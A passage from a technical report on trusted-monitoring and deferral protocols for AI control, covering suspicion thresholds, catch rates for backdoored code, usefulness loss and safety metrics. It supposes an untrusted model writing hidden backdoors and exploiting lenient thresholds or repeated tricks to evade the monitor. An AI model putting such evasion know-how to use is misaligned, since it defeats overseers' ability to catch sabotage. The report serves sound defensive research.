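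Much of that difference may come from where each model sets its threshold. If both models' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, those results would imply areas under the ROC curve of about 0.95 for pplx and 0.93 for gpt-6-sol (computed). The two models would then rank the items about equally well, and moving the threshold could make either behave much like the other. A deferral system can move its threshold only if the monitor provides a score.

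### How well detectors find malicious code

Normal distributions simplify the arithmetic, but real detectors may do better or worse. Security researchers have tested several detectors on code that people wrote to cause harm.

Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, asked 13 language models whether packages from PyPI, the public library of Python software, were malicious. They tried five prompting methods and up to three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They tested each combination on the same 103 files, one per package, of which 10 were malicious.

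The models caught at least half of the malicious packages in 98.4% of configurations, but they often raised false alarms. In 51% of configurations, fewer than half of the packages they flagged were malicious. In such a configuration, a model that caught all 10 malicious packages must also have flagged at least 11 of the 93 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of about 12% or more.

The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.99 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the catch rate with the share of flagged packages that are malicious. But with only 10 malicious packages, even a perfect result is compatible with a true catch rate of about 70%.

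Average F1 was 0.74 when the models received only instructions and 0.23 when the prompt also included worked examples. Flagging every package would give an F1 of about 0.18, calculated from these counts, although Ryan and colleagues give 0.14. Qwen-3 Coder's F1 went from 0 to 1 with the same prompting method when the temperature was raised from 0 to 1. An experimenter should therefore fix the monitor's prompt and settings before scoring the clean answers, and choose a new threshold after changing either.

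*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) takes a different approach with Lily, a system that looks for backdoors in updates to open-source software. Lily runs the new version of a program on automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records the program's system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection). It raises an alarm if an input triggers a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce on the same input.

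Lily was tested on 13 programs, 3 with backdoors from real attacks and 10 with backdoors made for research. Each test ran 20 times. Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on individual code changes (commits) and 83% of runs on full releases. Its false-alarm rates were 0.2% for commits and 4.3% for releases.

Requiring behaviour to be both unusual and new kept false alarms to 0.2% of runs on clean commits. Looking only for unusual behaviour gave false alarms in 14% of runs, and looking only for new behaviour gave them in 10%. If the two kinds of false alarm were independent, they would coincide in about 1.4% of runs (14% × 10%). Combining two mediocre detectors can work well if they make mistakes on different code, though requiring both to agree can lower the catch rate but not raise it.

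Repeated runs can also turn a yes-or-no detector into a score. Each commit's score is the number of the 20 runs that raise an alarm. If one alarm is enough to flag a commit, Lily catches all 13 backdoored commits and flags 7 of the 432 clean ones (1.6%). If all 20 runs must raise an alarm, it catches 6 of the 13 and flags no clean ones. An experimenter could do the same with a language model by asking for several verdicts on each answer, at a temperature high enough for the verdicts to vary.

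*MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that combines conventional program analysis with a language model to search large collections of code in several programming languages. The tool first finds calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run commands or send data. It then extracts the code that leads to each call and asks the DeepSeek-V3 model whether that code is malicious. Giving the model whole files instead reduced the catch rate on Python packages from 96.9% to 91.2%, so a monitor's performance can depend on which code it is given as well as which model it uses.

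| Detector and material | Backdoored or malicious / clean items | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, commits | 13 / 432 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily, releases | 50 / 50 | 83% | 4.3% |
| MalTotal, Python packages | 3,188 / 3,256 | 96.9% | 4.3% (computed) |
| MalTotal, JavaScript packages | 3,438 / 6,107 | 88.9% | 3.6% (computed) |

All of these results are much better than the worked example's 57% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The MalTotal figures come from thousands of packages, some of which DeepSeek-V3 may have seen in training. On malicious packages released after the model, the catch rate was 92.6% for Python and 92.5% for JavaScript, so memorization probably doesn't explain much of its success.

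Zhao and colleagues also ran MalTotal on about 120,000 GitHub projects with suspicious patterns of popularity, and it flagged 1,553. Reviewers judged 502 to be false positives and set aside 487 that were openly labeled as security research or malware collections. The remaining 564 were previously unreported malicious projects. Nobody reviewed the projects MalTotal didn't flag, so the share of malicious projects it caught is unknown.

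About 32% of the flagged projects were false positives, compared with about 4% of the flagged Python packages in the benchmark. The false-alarm rate fell from about 4% to 0.4% (computed), but malicious code was so much rarer that false alarms made up a larger share of the flagged projects. An operator who relied on the benchmark's false-alarm rate would have overestimated the number of false alarms about tenfold.

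### How short programming answers differ

These catch rates don't carry over to a deferral experiment on programming exercises. Malicious packages have to do something to the computer they run on, such as stealing passwords or downloading another program. A solution to a programming exercise reads some input and prints a result, so a backdoor might only print the wrong result for certain rare inputs.

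A backdoored version of the function that counts how many appointments one person can attend might return a number that is one too high whenever the list contains a particular start time. This version makes no sensitive call, so MalTotal would filter it out before any code reached its language model. Lily would probably miss it too, because printing a wrong number uses the same system calls as printing the right one. Lily also needs an earlier, trusted version of the program, which a new answer doesn't have.

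The language models in the study by Ryan and colleagues had similar trouble with intent. When asked which of 47 warning signs were present in malicious packages, they missed 29% of cases of code that runs system commands, but 81% of cases of code that hides its own errors and 88% of cases of decoy features, which make a package look legitimate. A backdoor in a short exercise is likely to resemble those subtler signs more than an obvious system command.

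Exercises have some advantages for a monitor. The code is short, and Ryan and colleagues found longer packages harder to analyse. The task description also specifies what the code should do, so the monitor can look for lines that serve no purpose.

The trusted model's answer could replace Lily's earlier version. The experimenter would run both models' answers on many inputs and treat any difference as suspicious. But the trusted model makes too many mistakes for this to work alone. If the untrusted model solves 80% of tasks and the trusted model solves 50%, then on at least 30% of tasks the untrusted model is correct and the trusted model is wrong. Thorough testing would flag all of these correct answers as suspicious, so the false-alarm rate would be at least 30%.

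The code in these studies also came from people attacking other people's computers, rather than from a language model that may know how its monitor works. The only reliable way to learn a monitor's catch rate on backdoored exercises is to measure it on them directly.

### Held-out answers and finite-sample certificates

A threshold can look better than it is when it is tested on the same answers used to choose it. The safest method is to choose the threshold on one set of clean answers and measure false alarms and usefulness on another. Plotting the whole curve avoids this problem, unless the experimenter then picks the most attractive point and quotes its figures.

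The bias can be small. Liu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of deferral rates for their cascades and kept the best for each kind of error. When they repeated the choice using four-fifths of the items and tested it on the remaining fifth, balanced accuracy fell by at most 0.52 points. They had more than 1,600 items for each kind of error, and the drop could be much larger in a study with 100 clean answers.

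Some experiments need a stronger guarantee than an average false-alarm rate of 5%. For these, Shen calculates a *certificate*, an upper limit on an error rate that holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Shen counts the errors at a given threshold and finds the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. This limit is called a Clopper–Pearson bound, and it is exact even for small samples because the error count follows a binomial distribution.

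In the earlier example, 9 of 200 clean answers scored above the threshold. The observed false-alarm rate is 4.5%, but the 95% upper limit is 7.7%. Certifying a rate below 5% would require that no more than 4 of the 200 (2%) score above the threshold. With 2,000 clean answers, up to 83 (about 4%) could score above it.

A small sample therefore reduces safety. In the worked example with normally distributed scores, the catch rate is 57% at 5% false alarms, 53% at 4% and 40% at 2%. An experimenter with 200 clean answers loses 17 points of catch rate to get the certificate, while one with 2,000 loses about 4. Clean answers are easy to collect, so there is little reason to accept the larger loss.

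An experimenter who chooses among several thresholds also has to adjust the limit, since one may look good by luck. Shen divides the permitted chance of error by the number of thresholds considered. With 20 candidates, a 5% chance of error becomes 0.25% for each, and the upper limit for 9 out of 200 rises from 7.7% to about 10%. The experimenter can avoid this correction by choosing the threshold's rank before scoring the answers.

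Shen's own results show how hard it can be to obtain a certificate. He tested the eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using 200 questions from each set to choose a threshold. He wanted to certify that no more than 20% of the answers a model gave without human help were wrong. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified, and none did when the limit was 10%.

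### When a threshold fails on new tasks or subgroups

Both the quantile formula and the certificate assume that future answers resemble the ones used to choose the threshold. Shen tested this assumption by applying thresholds chosen on school science questions to questions designed to exploit common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. They were less accurate on the new questions, but their stated confidence remained high.

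A suspicion threshold could fail in the same way. If the experimenter chooses it on introductory exercises and uses it on contest problems, clean solutions may receive higher suspicion scores because they are longer and more intricate. The false-alarm rate would rise, and usefulness would fall further than the curve predicts. A new version of the untrusted model could also write code in a style that the monitor scores as more or less suspicious.

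When a task has several steps, deferring one step can change later scores. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose their threshold from runs in which the small model worked alone. Once the large model took over some steps, the small model faced different situations and its uncertainty changed, although the effect was mild. Self-contained programming exercises don't have this problem.

Even when the overall mix of tasks stays the same, a threshold chosen on pooled data can work badly for some kinds of task. Vangala and Navya tested a news classifier in 16 languages. For each article, they used a threshold to select a set of plausible topics, aiming for the set to include the correct topic 90% of the time. With one threshold for all languages, the set included the correct topic 90.2% of the time overall but only 77.5% of the time in Somali.

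Choosing a separate threshold for each language brought all 16 languages to between 89.1% and 91.0%. It also showed how hard Somali was for the classifier, which now had to pass 43% of Somali articles to a person instead of 9.5%. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough.

Lily's false alarms on software releases were even more concentrated. Of the 43 false alarms, 40 came from one program, libsndfile, where half the runs on clean releases raised one. The rate for the other 12 programs combined was 0.3% (computed), so the overall rate of 4.3% isn't typical of either group.

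The same problem could affect deferral. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and clean answers to hard tasks score one standard deviation higher than clean answers to easy ones. Backdoors raise the score by 1.81 in both groups, as in the worked example.

| Thresholds (all figures computed from assumed scores) | False-alarm rate: easy / hard tasks | Catch rate: easy / hard tasks | Overall false-alarm rate | Overall catch rate |
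|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all tasks | 2.3% / 15.9% | 43% / 79% | 5% | 50% |
| A separate threshold for each group | 5% / 5% | 57% / 57% | 5% | 57% |

The overall catch rates are calculated as if backdoors were equally common in easy and hard tasks. Separate thresholds for easy and hard tasks catch more backdoors at the same overall false-alarm rate, because a higher score that comes only from a task's difficulty isn't evidence of a backdoor.

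The same figures show why the honest and backdoored batches need the same mix of tasks. At the single threshold, the monitor would appear to catch 79% of backdoors if the red team put them only in hard tasks, but 43% if it put them only in easy tasks.

Separate thresholds work only if the system can identify a task's group before it receives the score. Programming language and contest level are usually available in advance. The experimenter also needs enough clean answers in every group, so a few large groups are more practical than many small ones.

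## Measuring and normalising usefulness

The threshold determines how many honest answers the system discards. The resulting loss of usefulness depends on how well the trusted model does the same tasks. The reported loss also depends on the scale the experimenter chooses.

### The usefulness formula

In the batch of honest work, every deferral is a false alarm, so the deferral rate *d* equals the false-alarm rate. The system keeps the untrusted model's answers to a share 1 − *d* of the tasks and uses the trusted model's answers to the rest:

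usefulness = (1 − *d*) × *K* + *d* × *T*

Here *K* is the untrusted model's accuracy on the kept tasks, and *T* is the trusted model's accuracy on the deferred tasks. Either can differ from that model's accuracy on all tasks, because the monitor may pick out unusual tasks.

A second version of the formula is easier to reason with. Let *A* be the untrusted model's accuracy on all tasks and *U* its accuracy on the deferred ones, where the system throws its answers away. Since *A* = (1 − *d*) × *K* + *d* × *U*, the first formula becomes:

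usefulness = *A* − *d* × (*U* − *T*)

The kept tasks cancel out, so the loss depends only on how many tasks the system defers and the difference between the two models' solve rates on those tasks. Suppose the untrusted model solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and the system defers 100 answers. If the untrusted model had solved 70 of those 100 tasks and the trusted model solves 45, the system solves 800 − 70 + 45 = 775 tasks, or 80% − 10% × (70% − 45%) = 77.5%.

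If the system defers answers at random, each model should do about as well on the deferred tasks as on the others. With *B* for the trusted model's accuracy on all tasks:

usefulness under random deferral = *A* − *d* × (*A* − *B*)

A useless suspicion score produces this straight line. The two overall scores are enough to draw it, without running random deferral.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on APPS

In *The Robots are Here*, a study of computing education, Prather, Becker and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each attempt 4,946 APPS problems once, and ran each program on up to 25 tests. GPT-4 passed every test on 36.1% of the problems and GPT-3.5 on 21.0%. These scores serve here as those of a stronger and a weaker programmer, though both models are now of only historical interest and neither was trying to sabotage anything.

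The table shows what would happen if GPT-3.5's answers replaced a random share of GPT-4's. The figures between the two ends are computed. The last column uses a scale explained below.

| Share deferred at random | Problems solved | Relative to GPT-4 alone | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 95% |
| 20% | 33.1% | 91.6% | 80% |
| 50% | 28.6% | 79.1% | 50% |
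| 100% | 21.0% | 58.2% | 0% |

The loss looks smaller if partly working programs get credit. On average, GPT-4's programs passed 51.5% of their tests and GPT-3.5's passed 39.2%. By this measure, deferring everything to GPT-3.5 appears to keep 76% of GPT-4's usefulness instead of 58%, even though the programs are the same.

Retries have a similar effect. Prather and colleagues also gave the models 30 beginners' exercises with up to ten attempts at each, counting a small formatting fix by hand as an extra attempt. GPT-4 passed 17 exercises on the first attempt and 29 within ten, while GPT-3.5 passed 15 and 28. GPT-3.5's score relative to GPT-4's therefore rose from 88% to 97% (computed), so an experimenter who allowed ten attempts would conclude that deferral barely reduced usefulness. Experiments should allow the same number of attempts as the deployed system will.

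### Relative usefulness and performance gap recovered

*Performance gap recovered* is a score on which the weak model alone gets 0 and the strong model alone gets 1. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, define it for a router, a program that reads each question and sends it either to an expensive model or to a cheap one. In the terms used here:

performance gap recovered = (usefulness − *B*) / (*A* − *B*)

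Under random deferral, the share of the gap recovered is always 1 − *d*, whichever two models are used. The APPS pair therefore recovers 95% of the gap at a deferral rate of 5% and 80% at a rate of 20%. For this pair, the 20% rate reduces the system's usefulness by 8%, so "80% of the gap recovered" does not mean that a fifth of its usefulness is lost.

Ong and colleagues had the same issue with their results and reported both figures. Their strong model was GPT-4 and their weak one was Mixtral 8x7B. Recovering half the gap between them meant reaching 95% of GPT-4's score on MT Bench (open-ended questions), 92% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and 87% on GSM8K (school mathematics).

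An operator deciding whether the usefulness lost to deferral is acceptable needs relative usefulness, or just the number of tasks lost. Performance gap recovered is better for judging how well the monitor chooses which tasks to defer. If it exceeds 1 − *d*, the system is deferring tasks where switching to the trusted model loses less usefulness than average.

Ong and colleagues also average the score over all possible splits between the two models, which gives 0.5 for a random router. One of their routers, trained on people's votes between chatbot answers, averaged 0.39 on MT Bench, worse than chance. Their best router, trained on extra comparisons judged by GPT-4, reached 0.80. A deferral system would mostly run at low deferral rates, and an average over the whole range is a poor measure of performance at those rates.

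The scale becomes unstable when the two models are close in ability, because the formula then divides by a small number. It is undefined if they are equally good.

Impossible tasks lower the plain share of tasks solved, but they don't affect either scale, because they shrink both models' scores in the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. Prather and colleagues found that many tasks in FalconCode, a different collection of exercises, depended on files missing from the dataset. Removing the tasks with missing material or faulty tests raised GPT-4's success rate from 45.4% to 74.1%, although it solved about the same number of tasks.

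### Losses at different difficulty levels

The overall APPS scores hide large differences between the three difficulty levels. The last column below shows how much of GPT-4's total would remain if GPT-3.5 took over 974 problems, about a fifth of the set, all from one level. (There are 974 introductory problems.)

| Level | Problems | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 relative to GPT-4 (computed) | GPT-4's total remaining after deferring 974 problems from this level (computed) |
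|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 974 | 62.9% | 44.5% | 71% | 90.0% |
| Interview | 2,972 | 35.8% | 18.7% | 52% | 90.7% |
| Competition | 1,000 | 10.8% | 5.2% | 48% | 96.9% |
| All levels, chosen at random | 4,946 | 36.1% | 21.0% | 58% | 91.8% |

Deferring from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 loses the fewest solutions on competition problems, about 5.6 for every 100 deferred, compared with 18.4 for introductory problems. GPT-3.5 is weakest relative to GPT-4 on competition problems, solving less than half as many, but GPT-4 itself fails nearly 90% of them, so there are few solutions to lose.

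A monitor that flags long contest solutions as suspicious would therefore have reduced this pair's usefulness only slightly. But if the untrusted model solved most contest problems and the trusted model still solved few, deferring those problems would reduce usefulness the most. Usefulness is worth reporting separately for each difficulty level, since the same monitor could reduce it slightly with one pair of models and substantially with another.

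### When suspicious answers differ from the rest

A monitor may defer clumsy code or intricate solutions more often than it would if it deferred at random. The table shows how much this could affect usefulness when the untrusted model solves 80% of tasks, the trusted model solves 50%, and the deferral rate is 10%. All the accuracies are assumed.

| What the monitor tends to defer | Untrusted model right on deferred tasks | Trusted model right on deferred tasks | Tasks solved by the system (computed) |
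|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| Easy tasks | 95% | 90% | 79.5% |
| Intricate solutions to hard tasks | 70% | 10% | 74% |
| Clumsy code, often wrong | 30% | 40% | 81% |

In the last row, deferral makes the system more useful than the untrusted model alone. However, even a low deferral rate doesn't guarantee a small loss. If the system deferred 5% of the APPS problems, and GPT-4 had solved all of those while GPT-3.5 solved none, the system would keep 86% of GPT-4's usefulness, compared with 98% under random deferral. In the opposite case, it would reach 114%.

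Chow's rule is a standard result about which cases a system should defer. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states it for a model that can pass a case to an expert at a fixed charge. The system should defer whenever the model's expected error exceeds the expert's by at least that charge. The paper sets the charge at zero or more because consulting an expert usually costs something.

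When deferral is used for safety, the operator can accept a lower chance of solving the task, because replacing a possibly backdoored answer has value. Suppose the operator would give up 100 solved tasks to stop one backdoor, and an answer has a 0.2% chance of containing one. Deferring that answer is then worth 0.2 of a solved task, so the system should defer if the untrusted model's chance of success is higher than the trusted model's by less than 0.2. If both models would probably solve the task, the gap might be 0.05 and the system should defer. If the gap is 0.6, it should keep the untrusted model's answer.

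A threshold on suspicion alone treats those two answers the same way. A system that also weighed the gap would lose less usefulness for the same number of deferrals. But it would be more lenient on the tasks where the trusted model is weakest, and an untrusted model with information about this rule could put its backdoors there. A red team would have to test the combined rule before anyone relied on it.

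### Deferral studies that compare with random choice

Several studies from 2026 measured how non-random deferral changes accuracy. All of them used low confidence or a related signal, not suspicion of sabotage, to decide which answers to defer. They therefore show how selection can affect accuracy, but not how much a particular backdoor monitor would reduce usefulness.

The most relevant paper is *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026, not the Li who led the AlphaCode study). It describes a small model trained to read reports of clinical trials and decide whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. This model answered 92.7% of 1,218 test questions correctly, compared with 87.5% for Gemma 4 31B-it, a much larger general-purpose model without this training. Passing the small model's least confident answers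 to Gemma therefore meant deferring from a stronger model to a weaker one, as in the sabotage setting.

| Share deferred, least confident first | Accuracy of the combination | Expected accuracy with random deferral | Change in correct answers since the row above (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.7% | 92.7% | |
| 10% | 93.3% | 92.2% | +8 |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.7% | −20 |
| 30% | 89.7% | 91.1% | −25 |
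| 50% | 87.7% | 90.1% | −24 |
| 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% | −2 |

Deferring the least confident 10% may have helped slightly, but Li doesn't claim a gain and gives no interval for it. Deferring the least confident 30% or 50% was clearly worse in this sample than choosing at random.

This happens because Gemma gets 63 fewer questions right than the small model, and 61 of those are in the less confident half of the small model's answers (last column). Questions with low confidence were hard for the small model but usually even harder for Gemma. A suspicion score that rises with difficulty could go wrong in the same way.

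At 50% deferral, the combination keeps 94.6% of the small model's accuracy but recovers only 3% of the performance gap (both computed). The loss of accuracy is modest, but deferring questions at random would recover 50% of the gap, so the actual choice of questions was much worse than random.

Li also tried deferring the questions on which Gemma was most confident. Deferring half the questions this way lowered accuracy only from 92.7% to 92.6%. This method requires Gemma's answer to every question, but a deferral experiment collects those answers anyway. The result suggests that the trusted model's confidence could help predict which deferrals will reduce usefulness only slightly.

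An earlier version of the small model, trained on more articles, scored 94.1% alone. Passing its least confident answers to Gemma lowered accuracy at every deferral rate tested, for example to 92.9% when 10% of answers were deferred. A better first model leaves fewer mistakes for a weaker one to correct.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) found the same limit in the video game Doom. A fast model chose commands, such as attacking or opening a door, and its lowest-confidence choices were deferred to a slower reasoning model. On 600 decisions, the most accurate fast model agreed with a rule-based program 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the reasoning model. Deferring 30% of the fast model's decisions lowered agreement to 84%, and deferring 50% lowered it to 83%. Deferral never improved on the fast model alone, but deferring by confidence beat deferring at random, which would have given about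 81% at the 30% rate (computed).

Across the fast models with no training on the game, the gain over random deferral closely followed how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones (rank correlation 0.87). For two of the most accurate of these models, confidence was a poor guide to correctness, and deferring by confidence was no better than deferring at random. A suspicion score that tracks sabotage and is unrelated to either model's programming ability should likewise give about the same usefulness as random deferral. Random deferral therefore provides a sensible first estimate of how much usefulness deferral loses, to be replaced by a measurement once both models' answers are available.

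There is also some evidence from code, though in this case a weaker model deferred to a stronger one. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, let an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer first and passed some of its tasks to a 70-billion-parameter one. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, choosing tasks by confidence recovered an average of 66% to 69% of the performance gap, depending on how they adjusted the confidence scores. Random choice recovers 50%. Choosing by confidence therefore helps on code, but less than on school mathematics, where the same method recovered about 75%.

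On many tasks, deferring loses no usefulness because both models succeed or both fail. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) reports that a selector with perfect knowledge needs GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions in *RouterBench*, a collection of stored answers from 11 models. For the rest, at least one cheaper model does just as well. A deferral system usually has only one trusted model to fall back on, so the share of tasks it can defer without losing usefulness will be smaller.

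Sampling error in these comparisons is smaller than the error in each score would suggest, because the system and the untrusted model give identical answers on every task that isn't deferred. Suppose an experimenter defers a random 5% of 1,000 tasks, and the untrusted model scores 80% on the full set. Suppose also that only the untrusted model solves 35% of the tasks, only the trusted model solves 5%, and both or neither solve the rest. The expected loss from deferring is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 points either way, while the interval for the untrusted model's own score is 2.5 points either way. The experimenter should therefore calculate the interval for the loss from the differences on each task, since comparing the two scores' separate intervals would make a real loss look like sampling error.

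### Counting only the tasks that the untrusted model solves

An experimenter may want to drop every task that the untrusted model gets wrong. The remaining honest answers all pass the tests, which makes a false alarm easier to interpret. But deferral can then no longer improve any answer, because the untrusted model scores 100% by construction and the trusted model can at best match it.

In Li, both models were right on 1,029 of the 1,218 questions and both were wrong on 52. The small model alone was right on 100, and Gemma alone on 37. Across all questions, deferring everything to Gemma gives 1,066 correct answers, or 94.4% of the small model's 1,129. Counting only the 1,129 questions that the small model got right, it gives 1,029, or 91.1%. The measured loss grows from 5.6% to 8.9% because the second count excludes the 37 questions that only Gemma got right.

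The same calculation for APPS requires knowing which problems both models solved, but Prather and colleagues give only totals. If GPT-4 solved everything that GPT-3.5 did, deferring 20% at random keeps 91.6% with or without filtering. If the models' successes were independent within each difficulty level, the filtered figure would be about 85% (computed). The first case is probably closer to the truth, since models tend to solve the same problems. In the clinical trial study, the small model was also right on 97% of the questions that Gemma got right.

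A curve drawn from filtered tasks therefore tends to exaggerate how much deferral reduces usefulness, and it isn't comparable with one drawn from all tasks. Anyone publishing such a curve should say which tasks it includes and report how many tasks both models got right, only the trusted model got right, only the untrusted model got right, and neither got right, so that readers can work out either version.

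### The gap between more recent models

Newer models solve far more problems than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the ratio of a strong model's score to a weak model's may not have changed. The table compares the APPS pair with pairs from two benchmarks described earlier. The *CodeHacker* scores use the stricter tests.

| Untrusted / trusted model | Problems | Scores | Gap | Usefulness at 5% random deferral (computed) | Usefulness at 20% random deferral (computed) |
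|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 / GPT-3.5 | APPS | 36.1% / 21.0% | 15.1 points | 97.9% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 / Qwen3-32B | *CodeHacker* | 81.6% / 47.5% | 34.1 points | 97.9% | 91.6% |
| o4-mini-high / Qwen3-8B | *AetherCode*, easy | 65.3% / 23.7% | 41.6 points | 96.8% | 87.3% |
| o4-mini-high / Qwen3-8B | *AetherCode*, hard | 8.0% / 0.8% | 7.2 points | 95.5% | 82.0% |

The DeepSeek pair has almost exactly the same ratio as the 2023 pair, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so its relative usefulness falls at about the same rate. But it loses more than twice as many tasks, which relative usefulness alone doesn't show. At a deferral rate of 20%, the DeepSeek pair loses 6.8 solved tasks per 100, compared with 3.0 for the 2023 pair.

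These pairs are behind the newest models, and the loss for a current pair depends mostly on which model the operators are willing to trust. Suppose the untrusted model improves to 95% on the *CodeHacker* problems. If the trusted model stays at 47.5%, random deferral at 20% keeps 90% of the system's usefulness. If the operators can trust a model that solves 85%, the same deferral rate keeps 97.9%. These figures are all assumed or computed. With the stronger trusted model, the operators could defer four times as many answers for about the same relative loss.

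## Measuring safety when backdoored answers are rare

Safety is harder to measure than usefulness because it depends only on backdoored answers, which a real model might write rarely or never. "Safety" can also refer to several quantities, and their values can differ greatly at the same threshold.

### One threshold, three safety figures

Suppose an untrusted model writes 10,000 answers, 1% of which contain a backdoor. The monitor from the earlier ROC example checks them, using a threshold that flags 5% of clean answers and about 57% of backdoored ones. Every figure in this example is assumed or computed.

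Of the 100 backdoored answers, the system defers 57 and accepts 43. The catch rate is therefore 57%.

The 43 accepted backdoors are 0.43% of all 10,000 answers. Traub and colleagues call this kind of figure *generalised risk*, meaning the failures that a system accepts as a share of everything it processes. With *p* for the share of answers that contain a backdoor:

generalised risk = *p* × (1 − catch rate)

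An operator may also want to know the chance that a whole series contains no accepted backdoor. If the series includes three backdoors and the monitor independently catches each one with probability 0.567, that chance is 0.567³, or about 18%. At a catch rate of 83.4%, the chance rises to about 58%.

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Generalised risk, with 1% of answers backdoored | Chance that three backdoors are all caught | Chance that 100 answers include no accepted backdoor |
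|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.70% | 3% | 50% |
| 5% | 57% | 0.43% | 18% | 65% |
| 10% | 70% | 0.30% | 35% | 74% |
| 20% | 83% | 0.17% | 58% | 85% |
| 30% | 90% | 0.10% | 73% | 91% |

The last column treats the number of backdoors as random. A series of 100 answers contains one backdoor on average, and 37% of such series contain none. For *N* answers, the chance is:

(1 − generalised risk)^*N*

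At the 5% threshold, this gives 65% for 100 answers, 27% for 300 and 1.3% for 1,000. A series of 300 answers contains three backdoors on average, but its 27% is higher than the 18% for exactly three backdoors because some series contain fewer.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more general version of this formula for harmful outputs. They multiply together each query's chance of causing no harm, so the chances can differ between queries. They found that the risk over many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to cause harm.

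Multiplying the generalised risk by *N* gives the expected number of accepted backdoors. This expected number is close to the chance of accepting at least one backdoor only when it is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one in a day is 63% (computed).

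Generalised risk is a good guide to total harm if each accepted backdoor does a little damage, but it can be falsely reassuring if a single backdoor could be disastrous. For example, if the model writes one backdoor in 10,000 answers, generalised risk is 0.0043%, even though that backdoor has a 43% chance of getting through.

The catch rate is the only figure that doesn't depend on how many backdoors the model writes, so it makes sense to plot it and report the others for a few assumed values of *p* or a few series lengths.

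### Correlated misses

The 18% for three backdoors depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor's chance of catching each one is independent of the others. A model might use the same trick three times, and a monitor that misses it once will probably miss it again. The table compares four cases, each with an average catch rate of 57% (all figures assumed or computed).

| The three backdoors in a series | All three caught | At least one caught |
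|---|---|---|
| Independent, each caught 57% of the time | 18% | 92% |
| The same trick, so the monitor catches all or none | 57% | 57% |
| All obvious (90% caught) in half the series, all subtle (24% caught) in the other half | 37% | 78% |
| One obvious (90%), one average (57%) and one subtle (24%) in every series | 12% | 97% |

The system accepts an average of 1.3 backdoors per series in every row, so generalised risk is the same throughout. Repeating one trick triples the chance that the system accepts no backdoors, but also raises the chance that it accepts all three from 8% to 43%.

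The last row shows that an estimate based on independence can also be too optimistic. The catches in that row are independent, but the catch rates differ within the series, and the product of unequal rates is lower than the cube of their average. An experimenter who knows only the pooled catch rate can't tell which row applies.

The red team could write its backdoors in series of three and count how often the monitor catches all three. This requires no assumption about correlation within a series, but 100 backdoors make only 33 series. If the monitor caught all three backdoors in 6 of the 33 series, the 95% interval for its true chance of doing so would run from about 9% to 34% (computed).

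### Why averaging selective risk misleads

The *selective risk* on a risk–coverage curve counts the same failures as generalised risk but divides them by the number of accepted answers only. At the 5% threshold, 43 of the 9,448 accepted answers are failures, so selective risk is 0.46%, compared with a generalised risk of 0.43%.

The gap between selective risk and generalised risk grows as the system accepts fewer answers. If it accepted only the 10 least suspicious of the 10,000 answers and one of those 10 contained a backdoor, selective risk would be 10% and generalised risk would be 0.01%.

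Traub and colleagues consider selective risk useful at a single threshold because it is the chance that an accepted answer is bad. They object to averaging it over all thresholds, as the standard area under the risk–coverage curve does. A failure that looks very safe is still accepted when few other answers are, and it then makes up a large share of the accepted answers, so the average gives it too much weight.

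Suppose two monitors rank the same 1,000 answers, 10 of them backdoored. Monitor A ranks nine of the backdoored answers as the most suspicious and the tenth as the least. Monitor B ranks all ten around 600th, counting up from the least suspicious. Lower is better for both averages in the table.

| Monitor | Area under the ROC curve (computed) | Average selective risk (computed) | Average generalised risk (computed) |
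|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.75% | 0.10% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.51% | 0.40% |

Monitor A catches nine backdoors by deferring nine answers, while monitor B would still have caught none after deferring 395. An experimenter who compared average selective risk would nevertheless choose monitor B. Average selective risk counts a backdoor in the least suspicious position about 11 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking, compared with twice as much for average generalised risk.

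Traub and colleagues found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs for classifiers to label. One method was more accurate than the other and ranked its own mistakes better, yet its average selective risk was worse. This happened because it made a handful of its 446 mistakes with very high confidence. The photographs it got wrong with such confidence were ambiguous or mislabeled in the dataset.

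A batch of backdoored answers could contain similar errors. If a red-team member writes a backdoor that doesn't work, the answer is actually clean, and a good monitor may give it a very low suspicion score. Average selective risk would magnify the effect of that one error.

Average generalised risk has a simple formula. For backdoors, with *A* for the area under the ROC curve:

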